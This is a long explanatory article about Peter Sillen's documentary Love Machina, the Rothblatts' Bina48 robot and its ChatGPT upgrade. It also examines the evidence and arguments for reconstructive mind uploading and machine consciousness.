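# Love Machina, Peter Sillen's documentary on mind uploading and the Bina48 robot

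## The film, its director and the people in it

*Love Machina* is a 2024 American documentary by Peter Sillen about Martine and Bina Rothblatt, a married couple who hope that technology will let them stay together after their bodies die. Much of the film is about Bina48, a robotic head and shoulders with Bina's face. It answers questions aloud, drawing on her recorded memories and opinions. Hanson Robotics, a company that makes lifelike robots, built Bina48 for the Rothblatts. Sillen followed the robot, and eventually the couple, from 2017 to 2023.

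The Rothblatts hope the robot will lead to a form of mind uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer. Most proposals for uploading begin with a very detailed brain scan. The Rothblatts instead want to collect so much of what a person has said, written and done that future software can rebuild the mind from the record. This approach is called reconstructive uploading.

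Festival publicity tends to conflate the hope of mind uploading with the actual robot. In Sundance Institute's *Love Machina* entry, the couple commission Bina48 "to transfer Bina's consciousness from a human to a robot". Nantucket Film Festival's *LOVE MACHINA* listing uses a more modest phrase, "an early sketch of potential digital consciousness", which is closer to Sillen's description. In *This Isn’t Just Any AI*, a Filmmaker Magazine interview from the time of the premiere, he said that even the Rothblatts would call Bina48 a conversation-starter and that they don't present it as a breakthrough in AI.

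Sillen is a New York filmmaker and cinematographer. According to the biography on DC/DOX's *Love Machina* page, he usually films people "living and working outside stereotypical 9-to-5 situations". He made *Benjamin Smoke* (2000) with Jem Cohen, directed *I Am Secretly an Important Man* (2010), and shot Kelly Reichardt's *Old Joy* (2006). His television film on the 1969 championships of New York's Jets, Mets and Knicks won an Emmy. Another, about a baseball pitcher the writer George Plimpton invented as a hoax, was nominated for one.

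None of this had much to do with computers, and Sillen found the subject intimidating at first. He told the interviewer for Science & Film's *BINA48 Meets ChatGPT in LOVE MACHINA* (2024) that he read constantly, trying to understand neural networks and large language models (the latter are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn from a great deal of text to predict the next word). He also read science fiction, because the Rothblatts drew on it. Eventually he felt saturated and went back to looking at what was in front of the camera. He is an attentive layman, so any expertise about minds and machines in the film has to come from the people he films.

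### The Rothblatts and their vocabulary

Martine Rothblatt, born in 1954, is a lawyer and entrepreneur who co-founded Sirius Satellite Radio in 1990. When doctors diagnosed her daughter Jenesis with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a life-threatening disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, Martine's search for a treatment led to the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. The company developed a drug that saved Jenesis's life and, according to Filmmaker Magazine, the lives of more than 40,000 other patients. It also made Martine the highest-paid female chief executive in the United States in 2013, so the couple can afford experiments that most people could not.

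Martine married Bina Aspen, a realtor from Compton, California, in 1982, and came out as a transgender woman in 1994. Each already had a child when they married, and they had two more together, Jenesis and Gabriel, who both appear in the film. The couple call themselves "Marbina".

Their movement, Terasem, promotes extending human life through technology, and its foundation runs Bina48. The name combines "tera", for Earth, and "sem", for seed, after Earthseed, the invented religion in Octavia Butler's novels. The couple also took an outlook from Butler, but their plan for uploading came from elsewhere. Reed (2024), in *Sundance Review*, writes that Butler appears in old interviews and that her ideas recur through the film. Reed also points out that Earthseed is about humanity leaving this planet and that Butler may not have concentrated on digital minds.

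Martine laid out that plan in a book, *Virtually Human* (2014), which supplies most of the film's terms. A mindfile is a stored collection of a person's recordings, writings, photos, memories and opinions. Mindware is future software that would make a mindfile think and speak as the person. In the passage that Hiscott quotes in the Daily Dot, mindware produces a program that thinks and feels as a human mind does, then adjusts that program's settings, "like sliders in editing software", until they match what the mindfile reveals about its owner. The result is a mindclone, which Martine writes will know that it is a software counterpart of a biological person's mind.

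Self-awareness is part of what she means by "mindclone," so a program that talked exactly like Bina but had no inner life would not be one.

Terasem's foundation states the plan as two hypotheses, which appear in Streaming Museum's *Meet Humanoid Robot Bina48, created with the mindfile of a human* (2014). The first is that a sufficiently detailed mindfile, combined with future mindware, may produce a conscious counterpart of the person. The second is that this counterpart could go into a biological or nanotechnological body and have experiences comparable to those of someone born in the usual way.

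LifeNaut, Terasem's public service, gathers material for both hypotheses. Anyone has been able to build a mindfile there for free since 2006. In 2010 Terasem added DNA storage, in case someone can one day grow a new body to go with the file. Customers in the United States paid $99 for a collection kit. This is closer to stockpiling than to testing, as the foundation calls it, because both hypotheses depend on technology that did not exist when the collecting began.

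Bina's own mindfile came before the robot. Bruce Duncan, who manages the foundation and travels with Bina48, created the mindfile by interviewing Bina about her life. Accounts of the robot's age differ, partly because they count from different points. DC/DOX dates the commission to 2007. Duncan told Publika (2019), in *Building Consciousness in BINA48*, that he and his colleagues got involved with the roboticist David Hanson in 2009. Hanson Robotics' *Bina* page lists 2010 as the year of release, and Filmmaker Magazine reports that the first version was completed that year. Most likely, the robot was commissioned in 2007 and working in 2010. Duncan was speaking from memory a decade later and may have meant the year his own work with Hanson started.

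Bina48's name has two explanations. Claghorn (2024), in *Minds Meet Machines Projecting Eternal Love at “Love Machina” Premiere*, reported that Martine traced it at the premiere to a prediction by the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil that memory capacity would exceed that of the human brain by 2048. Duncan told Publika in an interview that the letters stand for Breakthrough Intelligence via Neural Architecture and the number for 48 exaflops of processing speed and 48 exabytes of memory. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Hanson Robotics lists those figures as if the robot already had them, but Duncan called them aspirational, and he is surely right.

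### How Sillen made the film

In 2017 Sillen and his producing partner, Brendan Doyle, heard from Dan Lindau of the company Crossroads about an AI that was going to take a college class. The class was "Philosophy of Love", at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. They were not sure they wanted to make that film, but then they learned that the Rothblatts were behind the robot, which made the project more interesting to Sillen. Lindau had no money to offer, but Duncan gave them access to Bina48 and to Terasem, and they started shooting.

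A college term suited them because it had a beginning and an end, and because Bina48 was due to go to Hong Kong for an upgrade halfway through. The upgrade was delayed by a year and the class finished without it, but Sillen kept filming. When he filmed at Hanson Robotics, a second crew arrived the same day to start its own documentary, *Sophia*.

Martine and Bina liked the idea of a film but did not want to be in it. In *A Sundance doc wonders* (2024), an interview on Dropbox's blog, Sillen recalled that Martine gave her blessing and told him he could use anything of her that was already public. He wrote them letters, some long and some short. The money ran out after the class. Duncan kept calling about events, including one in Brooklyn, and the footage piled up until there was too much to abandon. At one point Doyle declared the project over. Sillen credits his own stubbornness for the film's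 survival.

Sillen took Martine at her word. He assembled an archive of her conference talks and cut a film from it. Nobody who saw the cut guessed that the couple had taken no part. He was delighted with this as a piece of editing, but he told Filmmaker Magazine that he found the portrait one-dimensional, almost a "fan film".

Sillen says the couple began to give him more access after they saw a rough version, apparently the same cut, and really liked it. At the premiere, Martine gave a warmer and vaguer reason. She had got to know Sillen and Doyle, shared Ethiopian food with them, and found them grounded people whom she could trust. The two accounts are compatible, but if the sequence is right, the Rothblatts gave more access after seeing a version that Sillen himself thought too close to their way of thinking. That is a reason not to expect hard questioning, though it doesn't make anything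 they say in the film untrue.

Once he had access, Sillen interviewed Martine and Bina Rothblatt for two hours each. He filmed them driving in Vermont, shot a jam session in the music room at United Therapeutics in Silver Spring, Maryland, and went to California to film Martine, who is a pilot. He estimates that about a quarter of the finished film is archive material and that the last act is 95 per cent new footage. He prefers vérité, the style in which a camera operator watches events and interferes as little as possible, but he says he rarely gets the conditions for it: "We're showing up, we're late and we've got two hours." The film therefore depends a good deal on interviews and short visits, and it has no long, unbroken observation of the couple or the robot.

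Sillen found the film's tone late, while rearranging the material every day through June and July 2023 with his editor, Conor McBride, and several others. That summer he was also filming the addition of ChatGPT to Bina48. He had come to think that a film about technology is out of date as soon as it is finished, and that he should build this one on the Rothblatts' marriage. This created a different difficulty because, as Filmmaker Magazine's interviewer remarked, the love story has no conflict, break-up or moment of doubt. Sillen, himself married for 33 years, admitted that it had not felt real to him at first, but more time with the couple persuaded him that it was.

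According to Reed's review, the film cuts between mindfile recordings of the couple from almost twenty years ago and recent footage, and also jumps back to the 1970s and moves forward from there. Full Frame's *Love Machina* (2024) programme note places the story of how the couple fell in love near the start. Sillen says that, besides the family, Duncan and Hanson, the film has a short section with Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk at MIT.

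Sillen cut a good deal of material, including the corporate side of United Therapeutics, whose work on transplant organs the magazine's interviewer thought potentially more important than Bina48. He also cut a scene with Zoltan Istvan, a prominent transhumanist, or someone who wants people to use technology to escape biological limits, including death. Istvan ran for president in 2016 and drove across the United States in a bus he had converted into a giant coffin to draw attention to life extension. The scene was at one stage among Sillen's favourite footage, but he dropped it because the love story gave the same themes a gentler setting than a rich person's plan to freeze himself before the world ends. The Rothblatts are themselves cryonicists, people who plan to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of later revival, as Sillen readily says. Without Istvan, the film shows a great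 deal of the couple's devotion but lacks an advocate of life extension whose case does not rest on a marriage.

### Festivals and availability

The film premiered on 19 January 2024 in the U.S. Documentary Competition at Sundance, in Park City, Utah, with the Rothblatts and Duncan present. POV Magazine noted that it won no prize there. Over the following months it played at Full Frame in North Carolina, at Hot Docs in Toronto on 27 and 28 April, and at festivals in Seattle, Washington and Nantucket. It had its California premiere at the San Francisco Jewish Film Festival. In Toronto, the Rothblatts joined Sillen for a public conversation.

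Festivals list different running times for *Love Machina*. Sundance lists 96 minutes. Full Frame, Nantucket and San Francisco list 97, which is probably the same version with the seconds rounded up. The Seattle festival's page on the film, by Mullen, lists 91. San Francisco came after Seattle, so a shorter later cut doesn't easily explain the difference. About 96 minutes is the safest figure for the version shown at the premiere.

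It is unclear whether anyone has bought the film. Hot Docs named the agency CAA as its sales agent in 2024, so the film was for sale then. Rotten Tomatoes' *Love Machina* page names a production company, C41 Media, but no distributor. The page has one review from 31 January 2025, a year after the premiere, which might reflect a small release or just a late review. Labocine's *Love Machina*, an undated entry in an online film catalogue, marks the film as unavailable. ScreenSearch's *Where to watch Love Machina (2024) in the UK* (2026) listed no British streaming, rental or purchase option on 14 May 2026. The film may have been released in another country, but none of these sources shows a distributor. People who missed the festivals mostly have to rely on Sillen's interviews and critics' reviews to learn what happens on screen.

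## How Bina48 works and what the film's scenes show

When someone speaks to Bina48, voice-recognition software turns the speech into text. A program finds or composes a reply, speech software reads it aloud, and motors move the face and head. Duncan outlined most of this to Luke Robert Mason in *Robotic Mind Clones w/ Bruce Duncan*, a podcast episode from the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Talking Galleries' *Bina48*, a speaker profile for an art event, the robot has 32 motors for these movements and can also recognise faces. Its makers modelled the head and shoulders on a laser scan of Bina.

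The middle step matters most to the Rothblatts because it uses Bina's mindfile. Transcripts of Duncan's interviews with her are stored in a database. The program can search them for something she once said about her childhood, for example, but it needs another source for topics she never discussed. Paste's *Ignore the Chatbot Behind Love Machina‘s Curtain*, a review of the film, mentions a "general chatbot AI" that works with the mindfile. Art21 Magazine (2017) adds that Bina48 drew on its earlier conversations with people, and on web searches when it had a connection.

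When Bina48 makes a remark about love, for example, a listener can't tell whether it came from Bina, a stranger at a conference, a web page or a chatbot's stock reply. Duncan doesn't mind the mixture. He compared Bina48 to a child who comes home from preschool with new ideas, and told Mason it wouldn't be fair to say that Terasem only wants an exact copy of Bina. At the time, the poet Sasha Stiles was mentoring the robot in poetry. This approach is reasonable for a robot that travels and meets people, but it makes Bina48 worse evidence for reconstructive uploading, since every contribution from someone else dilutes the record of Bina.

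Duncan is also usually in the room. Paste describes the film's title shot, in which a bearded man hunches behind the robot with his laptop plugged into it. Reed writes that Duncan controls Bina48 and that it could not function without him. Neither critic explains what he does on the laptop. He might only start the software and deal with faults, or he might retype misheard questions or choose between possible replies. Nothing suggests that he writes the answers himself, but the scenes don't rule out some help.

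Duncan called the robot a "crude, crude prototype" that ran on patched-together algorithms. Reed noticed that the on-screen robot had a drooping eyelid, jerky movements and a voice that sounded years out of date.

### The philosophy class and the demonstrations

William Barry, who taught "Philosophy of Love" at Notre Dame de Namur, had been inviting Bina48 to speak to his students over Skype for several years. In Live Science's *AI-Driven Robot Learns the Meaning of Love, on Paper at Least*, he recalled a call in which the robot mentioned that its batteries could last 150 years. A student asked what it planned to do with the time, and it replied, "I want to get a Ph.D." Barry treats this as the origin of the idea. In Filmmaker Magazine, Sillen guessed that Bina had once said she would like to go to college and that the software was mimicking her.

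*Robot Completes College Course (It Passed)*, in MediaPost, cites a university statement that Bina48 completed all the assignments, joined class discussions over Skype and took part in the formal exam. Inside Higher Ed reports that Bina48 also gave a presentation with a student partner and joined a debate against students from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point about lethal and nonlethal weapons. At the end, it received a certificate of participation signed by the provost. The certificate is not a grade, and it is hard to know what "passed" would mean without the exam questions and the robot's answers.

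Barry also told Inside Higher Ed that Bina48 learned "31 different versions of love". VOA Learning English's *World's First Robot College Student Learns About Love* reports that the class had 31 human students and that Barry described their surprise at finding 31 definitions. Most likely each student supplied one definition and the software stored them.

Barry organised this material using a method from his doctoral research, in which he had divided large concepts into four quadrants: biological and physical, psychological and intellectual, sociological, and existential. For a talk on eros, or passionate love, the program could give more weight to material in the biological quadrant. This is a sensible way to narrow a search. It requires no experience of love, and Barry and his students accepted that Bina48 would never have any. In their final presentation, Bina48 and its partner, Alex Rodriguez,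 discussed biological, sociological and intellectual representations of love, which are close to Barry's quadrants.

Barry says the robot's responses grew more nuanced during the term. He told Live Science that before the class, it might have been able to define a funeral but wouldn't have known that someone just back from one doesn't want to hear a joke. He may be right, but he taught the class, supplied the theory, helped adjust the software and then judged the result, and he doesn't describe putting the same questions to Bina48 at the beginning and the end. The debate is no better as a test, because the side that a former mayor of Belmont, where the university is located, declared the winner included human classmates as well as Bina48.

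The class does show that people could hold a seminar with Bina48 and get something out of it. Barry thought his students learned the material better because they had to teach it to the robot. That is plausible, and it would also be true if the robot were a fairly simple machine.

In October 2018 Barry took Bina48 to West Point to help teach two sessions of an introductory ethics course to almost 100 students. According to Axios' *This robot co-taught a course at West Point* (2018), developers loaded the robot with Barry's lesson plan and material on war theory and political philosophy. Barry asked them to keep it off the internet so that it couldn't fetch answers from Wikipedia. Bina48 gave a lecture and took questions. Barry said the cadets were "blown away" and took notes, but they also concluded that the robot didn't quite keep pace with the class.

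Keeping the robot offline made the lecture a cleaner demonstration than most. But we learn very little about Bina from it, because the knowledge came from books about war and a professor's lesson plan, and a robot with someone else's face could have given the same lecture from the same files.

The film also follows Duncan as he shows Bina48 to audiences. At the premiere he told Claghorn that he had met with an "almost absence of any negativity" on the road. Martine said this disproved the "uncanny valley", the idea that a machine disturbs people more when it looks nearly human. Their experience is some evidence, but people who come to see a famous robot with its friendly keeper beside it are not a random sample. Reed liked the film but still found the robot creepy. Paste's reviewer thought the people who looked astonished on screen had never chatted with the joke bots on old messaging services.

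### Adding ChatGPT

Bina48 was upgraded twice while Sillen was filming. The first upgrade took place during the delayed trip to Hong Kong. Live Science had called the planned visit a "face-lift", and it is unclear how much of the software changed. According to Paste, the film barely mentions this upgrade. The second, in the summer of 2023, connected Bina48 to ChatGPT and changed how the robot produced its answers.

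Duncan had told Mason a few years earlier that Terasem already had more than 15,000 LifeNaut accounts and was turning from collecting data to looking for mindware that could animate anybody's mindfile. A large language model does at least part of that job. The usual method is to search the person's records for passages related to the question and add them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt also includes an instruction to reply as that person. Because the model predicts each word from all the text before it, the reply tends to pick up the person's facts, opinions and turns of phrase. Developers can also fine-tune the model, training it further on the person's own words so that it imitates the person even without those passages in the prompt.

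Terasem has not made clear which method it used. Talking Galleries' profile lists "large language model integration" among the robot's current features but doesn't name the model or give the prompt or the size of the mindfile. The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness (2024), which belongs to the Terasem movement's religious arm, carried articles on new questionnaires for LifeNaut mindfiles and on chatbots that imitate authors. But there seems to be no public technical account of Bina48 detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the system.

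Freethink's *First-of-its-kind robot receptionist is like ChatGPT with a face* describes a similar machine, a humanoid bust at Britain's National Robotarium robotics centre. Engineers at Heriot-Watt University and the company Alana AI connected it to GPT-3.5, a model that also powered ChatGPT, and gave it information about the centre to make false answers less likely. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce statements that sound true but aren't. A robot receptionist might give a wrong room number, while the equivalent error in Bina48 would be a memory that Bina never had, which only someone who knew her well could catch.

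A convincing manner is also easy to produce. When Boston Dynamics put ChatGPT into its dog-like robot Spot, the developers gave it several characters to play, including a 1920s archaeologist and a Shakespearean actor. 80 Level's *Boston Dynamics Adds ChatGPT to Its Robot* reports that Spot's voice, tone and some of its remarks changed with the role. If assigning a role is enough to produce a recognisable character, then Bina48 talking like a distinct person is weak evidence that the mindfile contributes much.

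One scene in the film compares Bina48's answers before and after it was linked with ChatGPT. Filmmaker Magazine's interviewer called the comparison "just astonishing". Sillen told Science & Film that mindware had sounded like "pie in the sky", something 20 years away, until suddenly he was watching people install it. Salt Lake magazine also reports that the film shows Bina48 being linked with ChatGPT, but none of these accounts quotes the exchange.

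The improvement may well be as large as they say. However, Bina's mindfile was presumably much the same in both halves of the scene, and the new part was the language model. If so, the comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT converses better than the old chatbot, which hardly anyone would dispute, but it can't show how much the mindfile contributes.

Sillen told Filmmaker Magazine that an editor can easily make a robot look cleverer than it is, or make it fail, and that he didn't want to do either. He remembered times when Bina48 was amazing and times when it was awful. There is no particular reason to doubt his good faith, but viewers don't know how many answers he recorded for each one he kept. They also know which answers come from the upgraded robot, and therefore which ones they are supposed to find better.

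A more useful comparison would keep the language model fixed and vary the records. One version would have Bina's whole mindfile, and the other only a short description, perhaps that she is a Black woman from Compton who sold houses and has been married to Martine since 1982. Both would answer the same questions in writing, so the robot's face and voice couldn't influence the judgment. People who know Bina well would read each pair of answers, without knowing which version wrote which, and choose the one that sounded more like her.

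If the mindfile added nothing, they would choose its answer about half the time. Over 100 independent pairs, they would have only about a 3% chance of choosing it 60 or more times, so a score of 75 would be strong evidence that the mindfile was helping.

If the mindfile already contains Bina's answer to a question, a high score mostly shows that the software can look things up. It would be more interesting to ask her new questions in private and see whether the mindfile version comes closer to her answers. The testers should also avoid stories she has told in public, since ChatGPT may have learned them from the press. They would need to save every prompt and answer and keep the operator away from the laptop.

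Nobody appears to have run a test like this on Bina48. The score would measure how much of Bina's way of answering questions the records had captured, though even a very good score would leave open whether the system was conscious. Duncan told Mason that the Terasem project is a real scientific experiment whose null hypothesis is that uploading a mind is impossible. But he also said of the robot, "She's not a proof of anything," which fits what Terasem has done with Bina48.

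Bina48's current condition is hard to establish. An undated Talking Galleries profile, which mentions the 2024 film, describes the robot as working and using a language model. There seem to be no dated reports from 2025 or 2026 on its condition or on which model it uses. Terasem is still active. The December 2025 issue of the Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness included Ruben Novoa's article "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?" The July 2026 issue is largely about space, and none of its titles mentions the robot.

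### A robot of a Black woman

Bina Rothblatt is Black, and Paste notes that the engineers who built her robot were mostly white men. In the film, Hanson's engineers say that nearly all their earlier robots had looked like white men and that they had trouble with Bina48's skin. Young Black women in one audience make fun of Duncan over the robot's hair and makeup. Salt Lake magazine also mentions people giving Duncan feedback on whether Bina48 adequately portrays a Black woman. These scenes don't fit well with his claim that he hears almost nothing negative.

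The artist Stephanie Dinkins found a deeper problem in what the robot said than in its hair and makeup, which can be fixed. She came across a video of Bina48 on YouTube in 2014 and wondered how a Black woman had become the face of such an advanced machine. She told O’Dwyer (*In ‘Conversations with Bina48,’ the artist brushes with the future*, 2023) that most of the people she saw talking to the robot were white, and that she thought if they could talk to it, so could she. She travelled to Vermont to try to befriend Bina48, and has filmed their talks for a continuing project, *Conversations with Bina48*.

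Dinkins first asked the robot, "Who are your people?" According to *Conversations with Bina48*, a page on the project by the Austrian art space esc, the robot's replies leaned towards consciousness and the singularity, the point at which AI would overtake human intelligence. Art21 Magazine reports that it changed the subject when Dinkins asked what it knew about racism.

In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, from March 2026, Dinkins said Bina48's answers on race felt flat coming from the figure of a Black woman, "and that scared me." She believed the people behind Bina48 had good intentions. If they could produce something this flat, she wondered what people who weren't concerned with such questions at all would produce.

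Duncan told Mason that after Dinkins raised the issue of racism, Terasem invited Bina back for more interviews. She had a lot to say about growing up as an African American woman in California and the prejudice she had faced, and Terasem added this to the mindfile.

This episode shows more about mindfiles than any of the classroom scenes do. Duncan had tried to interview Bina neutrally, without leading questions, but the interviews still recorded little about a large part of her life, because a mindfile depends on what somebody thought to ask. Bina was alive, so Terasem could go back and ask her. If the gap had been discovered after her death, Terasem would have had to leave it or use software to fill it with guesses.

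ChatGPT makes such gaps harder to notice. The old chatbot changed the subject when it had no answer, so people could at least see the problem. A language model can produce a fluent answer about racism from its general training text, whether or not Bina ever said anything like it. Dinkins has noticed something similar with image generators. In Beyond Noise's *Stephanie Dinkins*, she says that their pictures of Black women have improved enormously, but that she is still using a technology "not of my making, or my community's making".

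She is not hostile to Bina48. When it told her that thanks are unnecessary between friends, she felt that the project was making progress, though she knew she was talking to a machine with limited data. She also enjoyed hearing it call itself a human, a robot and a mammal in one conversation, because the contradictions showed her where its information failed to fit together. Duncan had told VOA Learning English that Bina48 knows it is a robot and not a human, but these answers suggest it was less consistent than that. She found it most challenging to be asked about rights for robots when, as she told O’Dwyer, it still feels as though Black people don't have theirs.

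Other Black artists have chosen to work with the robot. The singer Nona Hendryx put it in an installation at Lincoln Center in New York, where artists and scholars talked with it in front of visitors. In Interview's *Nona Hendryx Invites Carrie Mae Weems Inside Her Virtual Reality*, she imagined a disaster that left only Bina48 in existence and said she wanted it to carry something from artists like herself and Weems. In *Digital Distraction*, Cleo Reed performed alongside the robot and asked, "How can a robot be Black?" For Hendryx, part of the answer is that Black people should help decide what goes into it. Their involvement may well make Bina48 a better robot, but it would also make the robot less like Bina herself.

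Dinkins eventually built her own machine, *Not the Only One*, from interviews with three women in her family. She too needed a larger body of text in addition to the interviews so that the program could talk, but she struggled to find any that didn't seem to her full of stereotypes. So she made her own, about 40,000 lines, which is tiny for a language model. The program sometimes answers correctly and sometimes replies with complete non sequiturs. Dinkins told Scientific American that she prefers this to "sitting my family's history atop historic cruelty".

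## The case for uploading and machine consciousness in the film

The Rothblatts hope that some successor to Bina48 will one day be Bina. For that to happen, four claims would all have to be true:

1. A mindfile can hold what matters about a person.
2. Mindware can animate the mindfile so that it thinks and speaks as the person would.
3. The resulting mindclone would be conscious.
4. The mindclone would be the same person, and not just someone very like her.

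The Daily Beast complained that nobody in the film defines consciousness, so the fullest version of the argument is in Martine's writing. The first two claims are about behaviour, so someone could accept both and still think the machine feels nothing. Someone could also accept that the machine is conscious but think that Bina is dead.

### What a mindfile leaves out

The publisher's description of Rothblatt's *Virtually Human* calls a mindfile "essentially a back-up copy of your mind". In Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, Martine says she is fairly sure that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences already exist in digital form.

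For speech, at least, that looks far too high. If Terasem recorded Bina talking for 100 hours at 150 words a minute, it would have 900,000 words. At 16,000 words a day, she would say about 280 million in 48 years, so the recordings would hold about 0.3% of them. These inputs are assumptions, and 150 words a minute is generous for an interview. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews of about two hours whose transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or 54 a minute. At that rate, 100 hours would yield about 0.1% of what she said.

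A small fraction might still be enough, because people repeat themselves. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, a language model's accuracy at predicting the person's survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Martine also has a good reply in a 2011 blog post, *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?* She argues that an exact copy is impossible but unnecessary, because people forget most of what happens to them and remain themselves. She wants mindware to copy a person's pattern of forgetting. If someone's recorded conversations are full of last week's sports scores but vague about last month's, the software would estimate how fast that person forgets sport and forget it at the same rate.

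The bigger problem is that a mindfile is not a random sample of a life. Terasem found this out when Bina48 could say so little about racism. CyBeRev, an earlier Terasem website, tried to cover everything with more than 100,000 questions developed by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. Answering them all at 30 seconds each would take over 800 hours, and people can only report what they know and are willing to admit about themselves.

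The interviewer for Filmmaker Magazine raised a similar objection, asking Sillen what happens to the unconscious if a mindfile depends on what people say, and whether people's words express what they mean. Sillen pointed to the monk Tenzin Priyadarshi's part in the film, then moved on to the film's warmth and music. He didn't say what Priyadarshi thinks about the unconscious or otherwise answer the objection.

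Martine could reply that video records hesitations and expressions the speaker never notices, as well as words, and that good enough software might infer a lot from them. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it works, and tests of language models suggest that people's accounts of themselves predict some of their behaviour poorly.

### Language models built from people's records

Park and colleagues first released their study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and revised it in 2026 using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave the model each person's interview transcript and some of their survey answers, and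 told it to imitate that person on questions whose answers it had not seen.

The model matched people's answers to the social survey 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 59.3%. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, which left the model little room to do better. Using the personal records therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two scores.

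The model did worse on the games, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 when it was given only facts such as age, sex and race, and 0.29 when it was also given the two-hour interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice every time gave an error of 0.28. So hearing people talk about themselves did not help the model predict what they did when money was at stake. This supports the interviewer's worry that words leave something out, though it isn't quite a test of the unconscious.

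Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results. They gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their "digital twins". Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 no better than chance. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and models given no personal information scored 0.734.

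A useful test of Bina48 would make a similar comparison, between a full mindfile and a short description. On this measure, hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference, though they raised the correlation from 0.145. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Peng and colleagues used both familiar and newly designed situations, and measured how well the twins distinguished one person from another on each question. They also tried several newer models, with little improvement. Park and colleagues used questions from a standard survey, and found that their best-informed simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The results suggest that good records can capture many of a person's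 opinions on familiar subjects but do less well with unfamiliar situations, which a mindclone that lived for centuries would often meet.

Neither study tested whether the model sounded like the person it was modeling. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed people's own phrasing, accuracy dropped only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A model can evidently do well on a survey without reproducing the way a person talks.

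In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system built from ten years of one author's messages could pass for that author in conversation. They recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In one version of the game, a friend chatted by text with both the author and the system, then guessed which was the author. The friends were right in 13 of 20 rounds. In another version, the system competed against a human friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judges picked the system as the author in 7 of 10 rounds.

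Both results are compatible with guessing, but the samples were too small to show that the judges were guessing. They would have needed to be right in 15 of 20 rounds to beat chance by the usual standard. The rules also set a topic for the players, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what one friend gave another for a birthday. A spouse would probably ask that kind of question first. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier test, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person, and nearly everyone who meets Bina48 on its travels is a stranger to Bina.

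### Would it be conscious?

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Martine argues that mindware is achievable because thoughts and emotions are "patterns amongst symbols", which could exist in a brain or in a mindfile. This resembles functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful argument for functionalism. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every input exactly as the old neurons did, she would behave as before and keep saying that she was conscious. If she had no consciousness at the end, it must have either vanished suddenly or faded.

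Chalmers finds it hard to believe that replacing one neuron, or one tiny part of a neuron, could make consciousness vanish. If consciousness faded gradually instead, at some stage the person would have lost, say, all experience of colour, yet would function normally and sincerely insist that nothing had changed. He finds this implausible too, so he concludes that the person would most likely stay conscious throughout. People who think consciousness is essentially biological can still accept the fading, though it is strange. The argument also assumes that a chip could reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

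Even if Chalmers is right, his argument does little to show that Bina48 is conscious. It applies to what he calls a functional isomorph, a system that reproduces the brain's internal organisation part by part. A program that learns to produce Bina's sentences might work in a completely different way from her brain, just as a printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a calculator without calculating them.

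The difference between reconstructive uploading and brain scanning therefore matters to Chalmers's argument. In one proposed method of scanning, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load this data into a simulation. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked, it would copy the organisation that the argument is about, whereas reconstructive uploading relies on guessing that organisation from the person's records.

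Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might get far toward reconstructing a person from their videos, writings and DNA, because there are only so many ways a human brain can be put together. With detailed brain images as well, it might rebuild something close to a functional isomorph of that person. LifeNaut collects the recordings and the DNA, but a large language model that answers in character from a mindfile is not doing this kind of reconstruction.

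At the premiere, Claghorn reported, Martine described consciousness as "a continuum of self-awareness", from extremely little to more than anyone alive can imagine, and said the core idea is being aware of yourself. This makes sense for babies and animals, but it doesn't establish where a machine falls, or whether a machine is on the continuum at all. A laptop can display a warning that its battery is low, though nobody thinks it cares. If that counts as a little self-awareness, Bina48 has some, but so do most household appliances. Otherwise, Martine needs to say what else self-awareness requires.

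In a Terasem journal, Martine Rothblatt (2008) proposed a test of whether the person and the software had the same consciousness. Two teams of two psychologists would assess both, spending 25 hours before and after, and their level of agreement would have to reach 0.8. She chose psychologists because society already relies on them to determine people's mental states, and she admitted that nobody would know whether a mindfile could yield consciousness until somebody tried. According to The Escapist, *Virtually Human* expands the assessment into a year-long process with a "cyberpsychologist".

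This would be a demanding test of behaviour. However, psychologists normally assess human beings and don't have to ask whether their patients are conscious. Agreement between the teams would show that they judge consistently, but they could all be making the same mistake.

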